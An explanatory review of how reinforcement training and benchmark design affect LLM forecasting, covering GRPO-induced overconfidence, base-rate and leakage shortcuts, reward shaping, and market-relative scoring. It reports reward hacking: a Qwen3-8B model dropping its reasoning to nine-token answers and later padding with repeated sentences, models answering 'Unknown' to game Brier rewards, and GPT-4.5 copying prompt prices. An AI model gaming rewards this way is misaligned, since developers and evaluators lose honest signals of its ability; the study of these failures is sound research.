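A more specific cause of overconfidence can be the way standard GRPO scales scores. It subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores to keep the adjustments at a similar size from question to question. This division also changes which forecast the training favours.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 85% and 95%. If the event happens, the 95% answer scores better by 0.02. If it doesn't, the 95% answer scores worse by 0.18. On average, the 85% answer scores better by 0.02, as it should, because it is closer to the true chance. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the difference. The 95% answer then gets the +1 80% of the time, so the model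 drifts towards certainty.

Larger groups have a similar problem. Ye and colleagues show that the model then behaves as if each outcome's true probability were divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so training pushes the forecast toward about 97% instead of 80%.

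Bereket and Leskovec's fourth training method was standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. On their made-up questions, it pushed the model to the lowest available probability for every category with a chance below 50% and to the highest for every category above. The average gap between forecast and frequency was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points when they left out the division. When they trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene experiments, the gaps were 29 points with the division and 4 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either test, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would have missed the larger gaps.

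The gene experiment also weakens the case that training on single outcomes, or repeatedly on the same data, must produce extreme forecasts. When the researchers left out the division, the model was still well calibrated on genes it hadn't seen, even though it had gone through the data 16 times and learned from one yes/no result per question.

Ranking answers by how close they came to the outcome creates the same incentive. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% in seven cases out of ten. The ranking ignores the size of the errors, which would teach a model to be cautious. *LLMs can teach themselves to better predict the future*, an earlier study by Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, trained models on pairs of answers to 12,100 Polymarket questions, ranked this way, and still reported accuracy gains of 7% to 10%.

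### What training on Polymarket questions taught a model

Turtel and colleagues compared several of these methods on real events. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date, and later added 100,000 program-generated questions. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

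With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One answer gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. In another, the model wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". When the researchers dropped the division by the standard deviation and kept everything else the same, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. Extreme forecasts are sometimes justified, so their share alone doesn't measure overconfidence, but the comparison shows that the division caused most of them.

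Lee and colleagues cite Turtel and colleagues for the risk that forecasts become extreme after enough passes through the data. But Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order, because they had found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments. The researchers added penalties for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and gibberish became less common. The penalties check whether an answer is readable, so an answer that relies on a shortcut can still avoid them.

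The table gives the main results. Calibration error here is the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, not the squared gap in Murphy's decomposition. The last column, calculated from the Brier scores, gives the base rate at which the best constant forecast would tie with each forecaster. If a smaller share of test questions resolved "yes", the constant forecast would score better.

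| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Constant ties at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 | 31.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 | 25.9% |
| Average of seven answers, trained with ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 | 25.5% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 28.1% |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | 18.5% |

ReMax, a related method, compares each answer with a learned prediction of its score. Both trained models matched or beat o1, a much larger model from 2024, but remained well behind the market.

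Turtel and colleagues don't compare the models with a constant forecast or give the test set's base rate. If the base rate was 31.6%, as in Li and colleagues' test, the untrained model only tied with the best constant forecast and the trained models clearly beat it. If it was 26.7%, Polymarket's own figure for all its questions, the best constant forecast would have scored 0.196 and the trained models would have beaten it only very slightly.

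The calibration errors limit how much the model can have gained by shifting all its forecasts towards "no". A forecaster's average probability can't differ from the base rate by more than its average calibration gap, and the model's gap was 0.089 before training. Shifting every forecast by the same amount could therefore have improved the Brier score by at most 0.089², or about 0.008, which is less than a third of the 0.025 gain. The rest must have come from changing some forecasts more than others. The model may have learned to read headlines better, to be less confident, or to recognize types of question with different base rates. Averaging seven answers would also have helped the ReMax model.

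A simulated trading test doesn't settle the matter either. The ReMax model bet one share on every question and made $52 on a total stake of $433. Most of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than prices implied. That could reflect insight or a tendency to bet "no", since "yes" is sometimes overpriced on Polymarket. Turtel and colleagues don't separate the model's "yes" bets from its "no" bets. The untrained model also made money, which suggests that some of the profit came from something simpler than skill learned in training.

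This study shows that a training method can cause overconfidence and that removing one step largely fixes it. Base-rate learning is still only a suspicion. Training on questions that nobody can answer yet, as *FutureWorld* (2026) does with a live stream of events, removes the risk of leakage but still rewards a model just as much for predicting the base rate.

### The model that stopped reasoning

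Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained models to predict which of two ideas for an AI system had scored higher on a given benchmark. The dataset has 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Each pair appears in both orders, so always choosing the first idea does no better than chance and there is no base rate to learn.

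The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a variant of GRPO. The model gained 3 points for a correct choice, lost 3 for a wrong one, and received smaller rewards for marking off its reasoning and its answer. After about 23,000 steps, its answers suddenly grew very long and its rewards dropped. The answers then shrank to nine tokens (a token is a word or part of one), just enough for the required format and the choice. The rewards recovered to about their previous level, even though the model no longer wrote any reasoning.

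Mule and colleagues call this a clear case of reward hacking, meaning the model earned the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. When they penalized answers shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice.

The collapse shows that the model didn't need written reasoning to earn the reward. It doesn't show that the model was using a shortcut, because a language model can compare two ideas internally without writing anything down. The other results suggest that the text was mostly unneeded. A model trained only to name the winner, without reasoning, was right on 77.1% of test pairs, more than any model trained to reason first.

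However, a model could take a shortcut by picking the newer idea, since newer ideas usually beat older ones. The researchers removed dates and names from the descriptions, but a model might still recognize an older technique. In the table, a model gets credit for a pair only if it picks the winner in both orders of presentation. The last row shows the score for a rule that picks the newer idea and guesses when both are from the same year. This score is calculated from the number of test pairs of each type.

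| Training | All pairs | Newer idea won | Older idea won | Same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the winner, no reasoning | 77.1% | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 72.7% | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then the same reinforcement | 71.4% | 78.2% | 60.5% | 64.9% |
| Reasoning examples, then GRPO without the division | 71.4% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% |
| Always the newer idea | 67% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

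Always picking the newer idea would have beaten OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 61.1% without special training. But the trained models can't have relied on recency alone, since they were right on 60% to 73% of the pairs in which the older idea won. The model in the fourth row often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It did almost as well when the older idea won, so this explanation probably had little to do with how it chose.

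The same-year pairs better show how useful these models would be to a researcher choosing between two new proposals, because neither proposal has the advantage of being newer. On those pairs the models were right 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a rule that picks a winner at random and keeps that pick when the pair's order is swapped.

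## How can training data and rewards be changed so that shortcuts stop paying?

The same-year pairs in Mule and colleagues' test remove the advantage of choosing the newer idea. Developers can also weaken other shortcuts by changing the training questions or the reward. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to build OpenForesight, a set of 52,183 training questions, and trained a model called OpenForecaster on it. Much of their work went into removing clues to the answers.

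### Taking the answer out of the question

The project began with about 248,000 articles that Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote three questions about each article, with background notes, resolution criteria and a short answer copied from the article. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked and edited the questions.

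| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek writes three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Maverick rejects questions that the article doesn't clearly answer | 295,274 |
| Maverick picks the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Maverick rewrites text that reveals the answer, and a program discards the failures | 150,500 |
| The researchers drop numerical answers | 62,279 |
| They drop questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 |

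DeepSeek had instructions not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions that reached the rewriting step contained the answer word for word. A model trained on them could earn rewards by copying a name from the question. Maverick fixed about 90% of these questions, and a program that searched for the exact answer removed the rest.

Searching for the exact answer can't catch a hint that leaves out the name. One question was who, in July 2025, would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitors. The answer was Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and the background notes mentioned that the Secretary of State issues such orders from time to time. Early in training, the model named Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, because the articles it had read described similar demands from her. Later it switched to Rubio and cited the background notes.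 Someone writing the question before the event might not have known which department would act, so the notes probably helped only because their writer knew the outcome.

Two of the five training questions that Chandak and colleagues print in shortened form also appear to contain the answer. One is about which country will receive water from the Lesotho–Botswana transfer scheme, and the answer is Botswana. The other is about which African country will host the G20 summit in 2025, and it includes a note that South Africa, the correct answer, holds the presidency. Shortening the questions may have put these names back in.

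To see whether the cleaning mattered, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, on three versions of the data with the same settings.

| Training questions | Effect on the model's forecasts |
|---|---|
| 30,000 unfiltered | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 with answer hints removed | Better than before training |
| 10,000 from Forbes, with every filter | Better still |

Chandak and colleagues suggest shortcut learning as a possible reason for the first result, but don't claim to have proved it. This is plausible, because a model that has learned to copy names confidently will do badly when the right name isn't there to copy. But wrong answers can also damage training, and 60% of the original questions failed the check that the article clearly supports the answer. One description of the second set implies that only the hints were removed, which would rule out wrong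 answers as the cause. However, the pipeline removes hints after it checks for wrong answers, so the second set may have differed in both ways. A more direct test would be to plant a wrong name in new questions and count how often each model repeats it.

The researchers took their test questions from other outlets, including Al Jazeera and Fox News, so that learning the habits of Forbes or CNN wouldn't help. This doesn't protect against clues that the recipe creates, because similar instructions produced the training and test questions. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. It also became better calibrated on general-knowledge and science tests. That improvement can't come from clues in news questions, though it could come from a general drop in confidence.

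Late reporting can also leak answers into the training data. The models read articles published at least a month before each question's recorded resolution date, but that date can be too late because some outlets cover an event long after it happens. When the researchers checked their candidate test questions with a model that could search the web, about 30% of the recorded dates were more than a month off. They screened the test set for this error but not the training set, because of the cost. If the training dates were equally unreliable, up to 30% of the training questions may have come with articles that already gave the answer.

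### Free answers instead of "yes" or "no"

OpenForesight's questions mostly ask for a name or a place. Chandak and colleagues chose this format because a model that guesses on a yes/no question is right about half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning. It rarely leads to the right name when there are hundreds of possibilities. The format also removes the reward for giving the same answer every time, since no single name is right for many questions.

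Free-form answers also reduce the bias towards "yes" in questions written from the news. A question about whether someone will find a body on Omira Street reveals its answer, because nobody would ask unless it had happened. A question about which Detroit street the body will be on still reveals that there will be a body, but the model has to work out the street. But with such questions the model gets no practice at judging whether an event will happen at all.

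An experiment with training sets of equal size showed this drawback. The yes/no questions came from Manifold and the free-answer questions from Forbes articles. The middle column is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better and having no confidence in any answer scores zero.

| Training questions | Score on free-answer questions | Yes/no questions from Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | |
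| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 free-answer | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

The researchers therefore added 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus to the final model's training data. OpenForecaster did better than the untrained model on 449 newer Metaculus questions, but part of that gain could come from learning the site's base rate.

The reward for free answers needed care too. The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its Brier reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is a, the expected reward is

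2aq − q².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals a, the chance that its answer is correct, and at that point the reward is a². Because a is squared, unlikely answers receive almost no reward. Finding an answer with a 10% chance instead of one with a 5% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.0075. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of questions, which gives a reward of roughly zero and requires no research.

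Chandak and colleagues added one point to the Brier reward for a correct answer. The expected reward is then a + 2aq − q², where a is the chance that the answer is correct and q is the probability the model states. The added a doesn't depend on q, so stating an honest probability is still best. But moving from an answer with a 5% chance of being correct to one with a 10% chance now gains 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as without the extra point. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding only correctness pushed the model's Brier score below zero, so it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

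Models can also take shortcuts on questions with free-form answers. When the researchers reviewed OpenForecaster's mistakes, they found that it often chose the most prominent or most frequently mentioned name. Asked who Chelsea would play in the round of 16 at the 2025 Club World Cup, it answered Bayern Munich, but the correct answer was Benfica. Before training, the model correctly named Zohran Mamdani as the Democratic candidate for mayor of New York, but after training it named Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of the state.

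Naming the favourite is sound judgment when the favourite is the most likely winner. After training, Chandak and colleagues' model also correctly picked Tadej Pogačar to lead the Tour de France after stage eight. Naming the favourite becomes a shortcut if the model only counts mentions. An evaluator could measure how many questions this shortcut gets right by testing a rule that always names the person or team the articles mention most. Chandak and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their model, which got 33% of the test questions right.

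The extra point also increases the reward for vague answers if the grader accepts them. An answer with a 95% chance of passing earns 1.85 on average, compared with 0.56 for one with a 40% chance. The researchers limited answers to a few words, told the grader to be strict, and used a different grader for the test so that exploiting quirks of the training grader wouldn't raise test scores.

### Balancing "yes" and "no"

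Developers who keep using yes/no questions can remove the reward for leaning "no" by balancing the answers. If 300 of 1,000 questions resolved "yes", the developer can keep those and a random 300 of the others. The best constant forecast is then 50%, so lowering every forecast gains nothing. This discards 400 questions. Giving the "yes" questions extra weight instead would keep all 1,000, but training would depend more on luck because a few outcomes would count for more.

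A model trained this way has learned how likely events are in a set where half of them happen. On ordinary questions its probabilities will be too high, and the developer has to correct them for the real base rate b:

corrected log odds = model's log odds + log(b / (1 − b)).

With b = 0.3, the added term is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. A forecast of 50% has log odds of 0, so the corrected log odds are −0.85, or a probability of 30%.

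| Model's forecast | Corrected, b = 0.3 | Corrected, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% |
| 95% | 89% | 68% |

The correction works because balancing multiplies the odds of "yes" by (1 − b)/b on every question, just as equal weighting of the two outcomes did in the test of PaLM 2. Adding the logarithm of b/(1 − b) to the log odds reverses this. But the developer has to know the base rate of the questions the model will face. If it is 10% and the developer assumes 30%, a model with no information about an event will forecast 30% instead of 10%, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04. This is the same penalty as for forecasting 50% when the base rate is 30%.

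Balancing "yes" and "no" answers across a whole question set can make it more valuable to know which source a question came from. In the earlier example of two equally large sources with base rates of 10% and 60%, knowing only the source was worth 0.0625. If the developer discards "no" questions at random until half the set is "yes", the base rates become about 17% and 74%, and knowing the source is worth 0.078.

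Balancing each source separately removes this reward. The correction then needs a base rate for each source, but those rates are in a short table, which the developer can check and update much more easily than a habit the model has learned.

### Pairing questions with opposite answers

A developer can also balance a set by adding the reverse of every question, so that "Will the bill pass by June?" appears with "Will the bill fail to pass by June?" Suppose a model gives p to the original and p′ to the reverse. Let m be the average of p and 1 − p′, which is the model's overall forecast for the original event. Let d be (p + p′ − 1)/2, which measures how far the model leans towards "yes" whatever the wording. The average Brier score for the pair is then

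(m − y)² + d².

If the developer scores the two answers together, the penalty for leaning is d² whether or not the bill passes, so the model can't avoid it through luck. PaLM 2's probabilities for an event and its reverse added up to about 0.86 on average, so d averaged about −0.07 and the average penalty was at least about 0.005.

OpenForecaster's results suggest that such pairs would be useful. Chandak and colleagues tested it on the ten consistency rules that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had used. On nine of the rules, training reduced the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, but on negation it raised that profit by 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063. Nearly all the training questions were free-answer, so the model had little practice with a statement and its opposite. The detailed results show that the guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall, although the main text gives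 44%.

Pairing real events that had different outcomes stops a model from always predicting the status quo, which reversing questions doesn't do. If 5 of 50 ministers in trouble left office, the developer can match each of the five with a similar minister who stayed. Predicting that everyone stays is then right only half the time, so the model has to find what distinguishes the ministers who left. As with any balanced set, the model's forecasts must then be corrected to the real base rate, so a forecast of 50% becomes 10%.

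### Rewards measured against the market price

Another proposal is to reward a model for beating the market. If the price is m, the reward could be

(m − y)² − (p − y)².

A forecast can be scored by subtracting its Brier score from the market price's Brier score. A model that repeats the price then scores zero, and one that gives the base rate for every question usually scores below zero. This makes a good test score, but adjusting the reward for the price in this way has no effect on training with GRPO. All the answers to a question share the same price and outcome, so the adjustment raises their rewards equally. If the price is 70% and the event happens, every answer's reward rises by 0.09. The group's average also rises by 0.09, and GRPO cancels the increase when it subtracts that average.

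Showing the model the market price can help. The model can easily start by repeating the price, and then only information that the price doesn't reflect can improve its reward. But this leaves little to learn from, because correcting a price that is 5 percentage points off improves the expected Brier score by just 0.0025, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single question. Using trading profit as the reward would create a different problem. If the model buys one "yes" contract whenever its forecast is above the price, forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same profit when the price is 50%, so the model has no reason to give an accurate probability.

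Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, a system for training a model to search and forecast. They compared the model's forecasts with those of the market crowd to test it, but didn't use the comparison as a reward in training. On geometric average, the model gave the correct outcome about 48% as much probability as the crowd did before training, and 67% as much afterwards.

### Training on live questions

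A developer can avoid leakage by training on questions that nobody can answer yet. The system in *FutureWorld* did this for eight days. It used templates and data from 72 websites to write about 2,000 yes/no questions a day, and kept 500 that covered a range of subjects without too many near-duplicates. Three small models with three to eight billion parameters had to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The next evening, the system looked up the outcomes and trained the models with the negative Brier score as the reward.

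The researchers then tested the versions of each model from before training and after each of the eight days on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the period for all three models, with gains in most subjects.

These results don't rule out a lean towards "no". The system balanced questions by subject but not by answer, and *FutureWorld* doesn't report the share of questions that resolved "yes" or the score of a constant forecast. One of its questions was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F on a given day. If a website lists ten such ranges, nine resolve "no". A model that learned to give low probabilities could then improve on all three measures and in many subjects.

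The accuracy figures are especially sensitive to a lean toward "yes" or "no" because the researchers count a forecast of exactly 50% as "yes". If 20% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", a model that lowered every forecast from 50% to 49% would raise its accuracy from 20% to 80%.

The system also discarded questions whose outcomes it couldn't find the next evening, an average of 36% of questions over five days. If websites are quicker to report that an event happened than that it didn't, this raises the share of "yes" answers in training. The models could also search prediction-market sites and earn rewards by repeating the prices they found. The researchers acknowledge this advantage and leave it for future work.

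A second test gives better evidence. The models chose among as many as 26 options or predicted a number, such as the price of pigs, and leaning "no" can't help a model predict a number. The trained models did better than the untrained ones over five days, although they had trained only on yes/no questions. But the test had at most 50 questions a day, and the models may only have become better at searching or following instructions. *FutureWorld* mainly tested whether training improved scores, and it checked for the "no" shortcut only indirectly, through this second test.

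### A partial test for shortcuts

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts on about four dates for each event. A model that ignores the news would change its forecast between dates only to allow for the time that has passed. Training on several dates therefore gives the model more chances to learn that following the news earns more reward.

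The table shows results for 230 later Polymarket events. Most have more than two possible outcomes, and this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2. Ye and colleagues also used OpenForecaster's recipe to train the same model on 52,183 newly written questions, so the table includes that recipe too.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
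| Equal probability for every outcome | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |

The gain from using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed (0.072) and smallest in the last three days (0.017). If the model had mainly learned to lower its forecasts as deadlines approached, the gain would probably have been larger near the end.

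To test what the model could do with the question alone, the researchers took away its search tools and all the articles. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than giving every outcome the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. So training seems to have taught the model to guess less confidently when it lacked information, and there is little sign that it learned to infer the answer from the question. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 0.725 under the same conditions, so it was possible to forecast better than the trained model using only the questions and general knowledge.

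When each model read the articles it had found itself, training improved the Brier score from 0.702 to 0.628. The researchers also swapped the articles between the two models, which allows a rough division of the 0.074 gain. Better articles account for about 0.016. The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 when neither model had articles, so that much of the gain may come from more cautious guessing. The remaining 0.023 would then come from better use of the articles. The division is rough because an advantage in guessing may shrink once a model has evidence.

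This is a check on one kind of shortcut, but equal probabilities are a weak reference. For the 40 yes/no questions among the 230 test events, equal probabilities mean 50%, and a forecaster who knew the base rate would probably do better. Ye and colleagues don't report a base-rate forecast, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from learning which kinds of outcome are common on Polymarket. AlphaBet also improved on FutureX, a separate benchmark, where its score fell from 0.612 to 0.528 (lower is better). This suggests that it learned more than patterns specific to one set of questions.

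OpenForecaster's recipe improved the score on FutureX to 0.583 but worsened it on the Polymarket events. The scoring method probably accounts for some of the poor result. A model trained with this recipe gives a probability for only one answer, and Ye and colleagues spread the remaining probability equally over the other outcomes. If two of eight candidates each have a 50% chance of winning, a forecaster who can name only one of them has a worse expected score (0.71) than one who can give 50% to both (0.50). The recipe also trains the model on articles that the developer has already chosen. When the trained model had to find its own articles, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training.

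## Which scoring rules and benchmark designs leave shortcuts the least reward?

A benchmark for systems such as AlphaBet needs a score that is hard to raise without judgment. A scoring rule can't guarantee this alone, because the value of a shortcut also depends on the questions and on what the organizers do with the scores. Shortcuts help least when organizers compare forecasters with the market price, choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and repeat the test over several separate periods. This design is slow and expensive, and a few shortcuts still work under it.

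### Easy and hard questions

Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare-event questions. Lowering the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 improves the overall score more than predicting the rare events perfectly does. To achieve that, a calibrated forecaster who is equally confident about every coin flip has to be right 82% of the time.

Other scores weight the two kinds of question differently. The last row of the table gives each forecaster's skill relative to the base rate, calculated separately for each kind of question and then averaged.

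| Score | Perfect on rare events | Better on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Log (higher is better) | −0.347 | −0.338 |
| Average skill (higher is better) | 50% | 20% |

The log score almost closes the gap, and averaging the skills reverses the ranking. But average skill exaggerates small mistakes about rare events. Forecasting 15% instead of 5% every time adds 0.01 to the Brier score, which is 21% of the reference score of 0.0475. The same 10-point mistake on the coin flips also adds 0.01, but that is only 4% of their reference score. Organizers who care about rare events can avoid this problem by publishing a separate Brier score for those events.

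### When forecasters answer different questions

Average scores are even harder to compare when forecasters answer different questions. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average Brier score depends on which events they choose to forecast. A contestant who can skip questions could answer only those with a market price of 2%, copy the price, and score about 0.02.

ForecastBench has this problem because its superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and new AI systems keep joining. Its solution, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe, is to adjust each score for the difficulty of the question. For a question from a prediction market, the difficulty is the market's own squared error. With m as the market price on the day forecasts are due, the adjusted score is the average of

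(p − y)² − (m − y)².

Suppose one forecaster answers easy questions and scores 0.05 where the market scores 0.04. Another answers hard questions and scores 0.18 where the market scores 0.20. The first has a much better ordinary Brier score, but subtracting the market's score gives adjusted scores of +0.01 and −0.02, so the second ranks higher.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the forecasters' scores. It treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and finds the numbers that fit best (a two-way fixed effects model). The table gives an invented example.

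| Forecaster | Brier, 2024 questions | Brier, 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | not asked |
| Old model | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| New model | not asked | 0.16 |

The old model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and the new model scored 0.02 better than the old one in 2026. Combining these differences gives an estimate that the new model is 0.01 worse than the superforecasters, although it never answered any of the questions they did.

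This works only if the old model stays equally good. Suppose outdated training data caused 0.01 of the worsening in its score from 0.13 to 0.18. The 2026 questions would then be easier than they look, and the new model would really be 0.02 worse than the superforecasters. According to Dominus, ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But a comparison that reaches back to 2024 then needs a longer chain of models, and each link adds some error.

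The market adjustment has a weakness too, because it favors forecasters who answer mostly uncertain questions. Dominus found that when the market's error on a question rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.067, so forecasters look better relative to the market on questions where the market's error is larger. The effect on the superforecasters seems to be tiny. Correcting for their mix of questions would improve their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

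### The current scores

ForecastBench converts the adjusted score, A, to the Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √(A + C)).

C is the market's average squared error across all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, and the market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so A is −0.0173. Adding C gives 0.0596, and the index is 75.6. Cassi AI's system had an index of 76.6 on market questions.

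That one-point lead is a Brier difference of 0.0047. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market is about seven times as wide, running from 0.0016 to 0.0354. For the overall leaderboard, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one it saw 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. So the leaderboard is not good evidence that any of these forecasters is better than the others.

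The index can't show change over time either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts and adjusted score were the same. It fell because C had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved.

*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, includes a correction acknowledging that the index also isn't strictly proper. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so it rewards forecasts more extreme than the forecaster's actual belief. This incentive fades quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the forecast with the best expected score is already close to the honest one. ForecastBench averages hundreds of Brier scores before converting the result to the index, so this flaw has little practical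 effect there.

### Scoring against the market

The market adjustment measures how much a forecaster improves on the market price. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) reverse its sign so that higher is better, and call the result the Alpha Score.

Suppose the price is 60% and a forecaster says 80%. She gains 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and loses 0.28 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 80%, she gains 0.04 on average.

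Copying the market price earns an Alpha Score of zero and forecasting the base rate usually earns less, as with the training reward of the same form. On the 500 ForecastBench questions that Lu and Zhang used, the best constant forecast would score −0.053. If everyone answers the same questions, subtracting the market's error doesn't change the rankings, but a score of zero means the forecaster was only as accurate as the price.

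Without that reference point, copying the market price can look like forecasting skill. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI systems on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

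An earlier version of the benchmark encouraged this even more. According to 2025 slides by Karger and colleagues, it scored forecasts on market questions against the crowd's forecast until the questions resolved, so copying the crowd's latest forecast would have earned an almost perfect provisional score.

Knowing the market price affects scores far more than most differences between models. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus reports that their median index was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, and repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 scored no higher than 70.9.

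Dominus also tested 527 forecasters against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and its Brier score is 0.0076 better, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw.

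Cassi's system and the superforecasters had the largest advantages over the market, at 0.022 and 0.017. Both results are significant without the correction, which Dominus argues is unnecessary because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked high on largely the same questions.

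A forecaster can reach the market price independently, so a forecast close to it doesn't prove copying. Human forecasters also use prices, and one superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. The Alpha Score treats all these cases alike, so it doesn't measure the skill of someone who matches the market without having seen it. It also requires a market, which many important questions don't have.

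### Shortcuts that beat the market

Some shortcuts can earn a positive Alpha Score. If prices are too high on average, a forecaster can lower them all by the same amount and beat the market without knowing anything about the events. On Google's GleanGen, where prices were about 7 points too high, this would have gained 0.005. Copying a newer price would also work if the organizers compared forecasts with an older one. On ForecastBench's questions, a price ten days newer would gain the same 0.0076.

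In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models news and current prices for questions on Kalshi. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them in sports. The table shows the five models they highlight. Calibration error is again the average absolute gap. The return is what a trader would get back per dollar by betting one dollar on every question, on whichever side looked like better value given the forecast.

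| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the price, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the 0.006 margin of error on each score. The other four would have scored better by copying the price.

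Even GPT-5's small lead may not reflect any insight into the events. The market's average calibration error was 0.069, so correcting the usual errors in its prices would improve its Brier score by at least 0.069², or about 0.005. The result would be roughly 0.182, better than GPT-5's score, without any knowledge of particular events. This estimate is rough, because Yang and colleagues average Brier scores by event and calibration errors by question, and a live forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier questions. Still, organizers should compare models with corrected prices as well as raw ones.

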